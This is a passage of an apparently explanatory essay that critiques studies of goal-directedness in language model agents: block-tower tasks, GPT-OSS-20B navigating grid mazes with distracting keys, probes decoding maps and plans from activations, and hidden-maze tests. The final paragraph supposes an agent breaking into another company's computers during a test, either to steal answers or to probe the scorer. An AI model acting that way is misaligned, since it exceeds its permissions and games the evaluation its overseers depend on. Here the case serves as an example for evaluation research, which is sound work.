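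The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, in a further test of how readily they rebuilt a collapsed tower. Everitt and colleagues take this to suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. The evidence for this is limited, since it comes from eight models in a single world of blocks, and three of the four tasks involve the same problem of dividing blocks between towers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that establishing the claim would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

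A model can score low for reasons other than weak pursuit of the goal. It may not work out how the parts of the task fit together, and in three of the tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. It may also have a second goal. Companies often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be accepting a shorter tower to keep its reply short. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

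A high score can also be misleading. A model that takes only one measurement in both the separate test and the tower task gets full marks for consistency, even though it could easily have taken ten. The method also leaves out runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred, and some of these may be the clearest cases of losing track of the goal. Smaller models occasionally failed to finish, and the others rarely did.

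Everitt and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat taller towers when told to "really go for it", though still well short of what its abilities allowed. It built shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The second result is hard to count as a failure, because a model that makes less effort after such a prompt may be following its instructions quite well.

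### A small model in a visible maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined what goes on inside it. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, as it moved through square grids towards a goal. Before each move, the prompt gave the model its instructions and the whole current grid as text, with letters for the model and the goal and symbols for walls and open squares. The model then chose up, down, left or right.

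Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. They ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs, and stopped a run if it took one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route. The model chose a move on a shortest route less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser. It also did worse when it was further from the goal, mainly on the larger grids.

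They then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal, all of which keep the task equally hard. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how often the model reached the goal or chose a good move. A system that always headed for the north-east corner would have failed these tests badly, but one that moved at random would have passed, since it does equally badly in every direction. The results therefore count as evidence of a goal only because the model also usually moved towards the goal.

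The next tests added a key. In one grid a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch the key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Another grid had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned from games and similar texts that keys bring progress, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt could also explain the behaviour, because it describes how keys and doors work and stresses that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. A hurried human player might also fetch the key after reading that. Running the same grid with a prompt that mentions the key only as a decoration would help distinguish the two explanations.

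In a third grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, more than the half we would expect if it chose between the routes at random. However, it might have preferred that route even without the key, and the results for the matching grid without a key include only its success rate, not how often it took that route. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

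### Reading a map from the activations

If the model walks into a dead end, it may not be pursuing the goal, or it may represent the layout incorrectly. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the model's representation of the grid from its activations. They trained a separate small network, called a probe, to predict what was in a square from the square's coordinates and activations from the end of the prompt. Applying the probe to every square produces a map.

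The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids, it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. It labelled the true goal square as "goal" in 83% to 99% of cases, but also gave that label to several nearby squares. When limited to one square for the goal or for the model's own position, it was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it located walls much less precisely.

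Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded map. The last column of this table gives the share of mistakes on the true grid that would have been right moves on the decoded map.

| Wall density | Right on true grid | Right on decoded map | Mistakes that fit decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
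| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the mistakes fit the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

The figures for sparse walls support them, but the average is less impressive than it looks. On an open floor, both "up" and "right" are correct if the goal is up and to the right, so any given move would count as correct nearly half the time on a map with the goal in a random place. In a maze without loops, a corridor usually has two ways to go, so 37.4% may be no better than chance.

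A more basic difficulty is that, at nearly every density, the model's moves fit the decoded map worse than they fit the true grid. If the map showed what the model believed, and the model acted on its beliefs, its moves should fit the map better. The probe most likely misses information that the model uses. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single square for the goal hides the model's uncertainty, and they show that the fit improves when they allow three, five or ten candidate squares for the goal and for the model's position. But the fit is bound to improve with more candidates, because one of them is more likely to make a given move correct.

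A second probe, used to look for plans, predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. The best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model began to reason and 66.5% of the time from those recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The earlier activations were slightly better for predicting the next five moves together, with all five correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

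The next move is unsurprisingly easier to predict after the model has reasoned about it, since by then the model has usually made its choice. The five-move result is more interesting, but random guessing is a weak baseline because routes often run straight for several squares, and a probe could beat it just by learning that. The probe might also be working out a route from information about the goal's location, even if the model has no plan. Arghal and colleagues reply that larger probes would then do better, and the largest did not. This is some evidence against that explanation, though a larger probe can also do worse because it has too few examples to learn from.

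### Knowing where the goal is

None of this shows that the model is pursuing the goal. The prompt contains the goal's location, so a model that processes the prompt well will probably represent it. Similarly, if we can decode the position of the electric shock from the simulated mouse's network, then the network represents the shock, but the mouse may be using that information to stay away.

We need to know what the model does with the location. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate questions, and we can answer only the first from the map. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises a related doubt about the method of classifying an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention by the role it plays. A represented location could play the role of a belief about where the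 letter G is without also playing the role of a desire to get there. It would be useful to give the model the same grids and ask it to count the walls or keep away from G. If the probe found G just as easily, it would have detected knowledge of the grid in the original task rather than the goal as such.

Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour through its activations. They took two versions of a grid with different correct moves, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the chosen move changed. When they copied a single layer of the network, the move changed in none of 456 attempts. It did change when they copied every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the answer. But copying every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so a change of move in that case is little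 evidence of where or how the model represents its goal.

The map is still useful because, when we infer a goal from behaviour alone, we have to guess both what the agent wants and what it believes. An independent reading of its beliefs, even an imprecise one, leaves less to guess. If the model heads confidently towards a square two places from the goal, and the probe decodes "goal" at that square, a mistaken belief about the goal's location explains the behaviour much better than indifference to the goal.

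### Larger models and hidden mazes

Very little of this can be assumed to hold for other models, or even for the same model in a different maze. When Arghal and colleagues hid most of the grid and revealed squares only as the model came near them, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its path for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model, avoided the walls on the same task but made the other two mistakes. Its reasoning, too, was nearly all about its current square and hardly ever about where it had been.

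These were informal observations, and newer models may do better. But they show how much the fully visible grid helps the agent. The prompt repeats the goal before every move and displays everything relevant to reaching it, so the agent never has to remember what it is doing. Nadia's travel agent has to remember fares it saw ten minutes ago on a website it has since closed. Its failures might come from poor memory or from losing track of the goal, and we could distinguish these causes only by testing its memory separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with the ability to measure blocks. They had hoped to include models that reason at length before answering, but those models often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

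The percentages from GPT-OSS-20B, such as the 17% for the useless key, therefore describe that model with those prompts. The methods are easier to reuse, since researchers can move the goal, add a tempting object or compare a model's actions with its decoded beliefs in many other settings, provided they have access to the model's activations and know its intended goal.

Outside such experiments, the goal may be in dispute. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test. It may have wanted to steal the answers or to understand how the test's scorer worked. An agent that wanted the answers might also study the scorer, so the strongest evidence would be what the agent did when it could have taken the answers, or whether it stopped once it understood the scoring.
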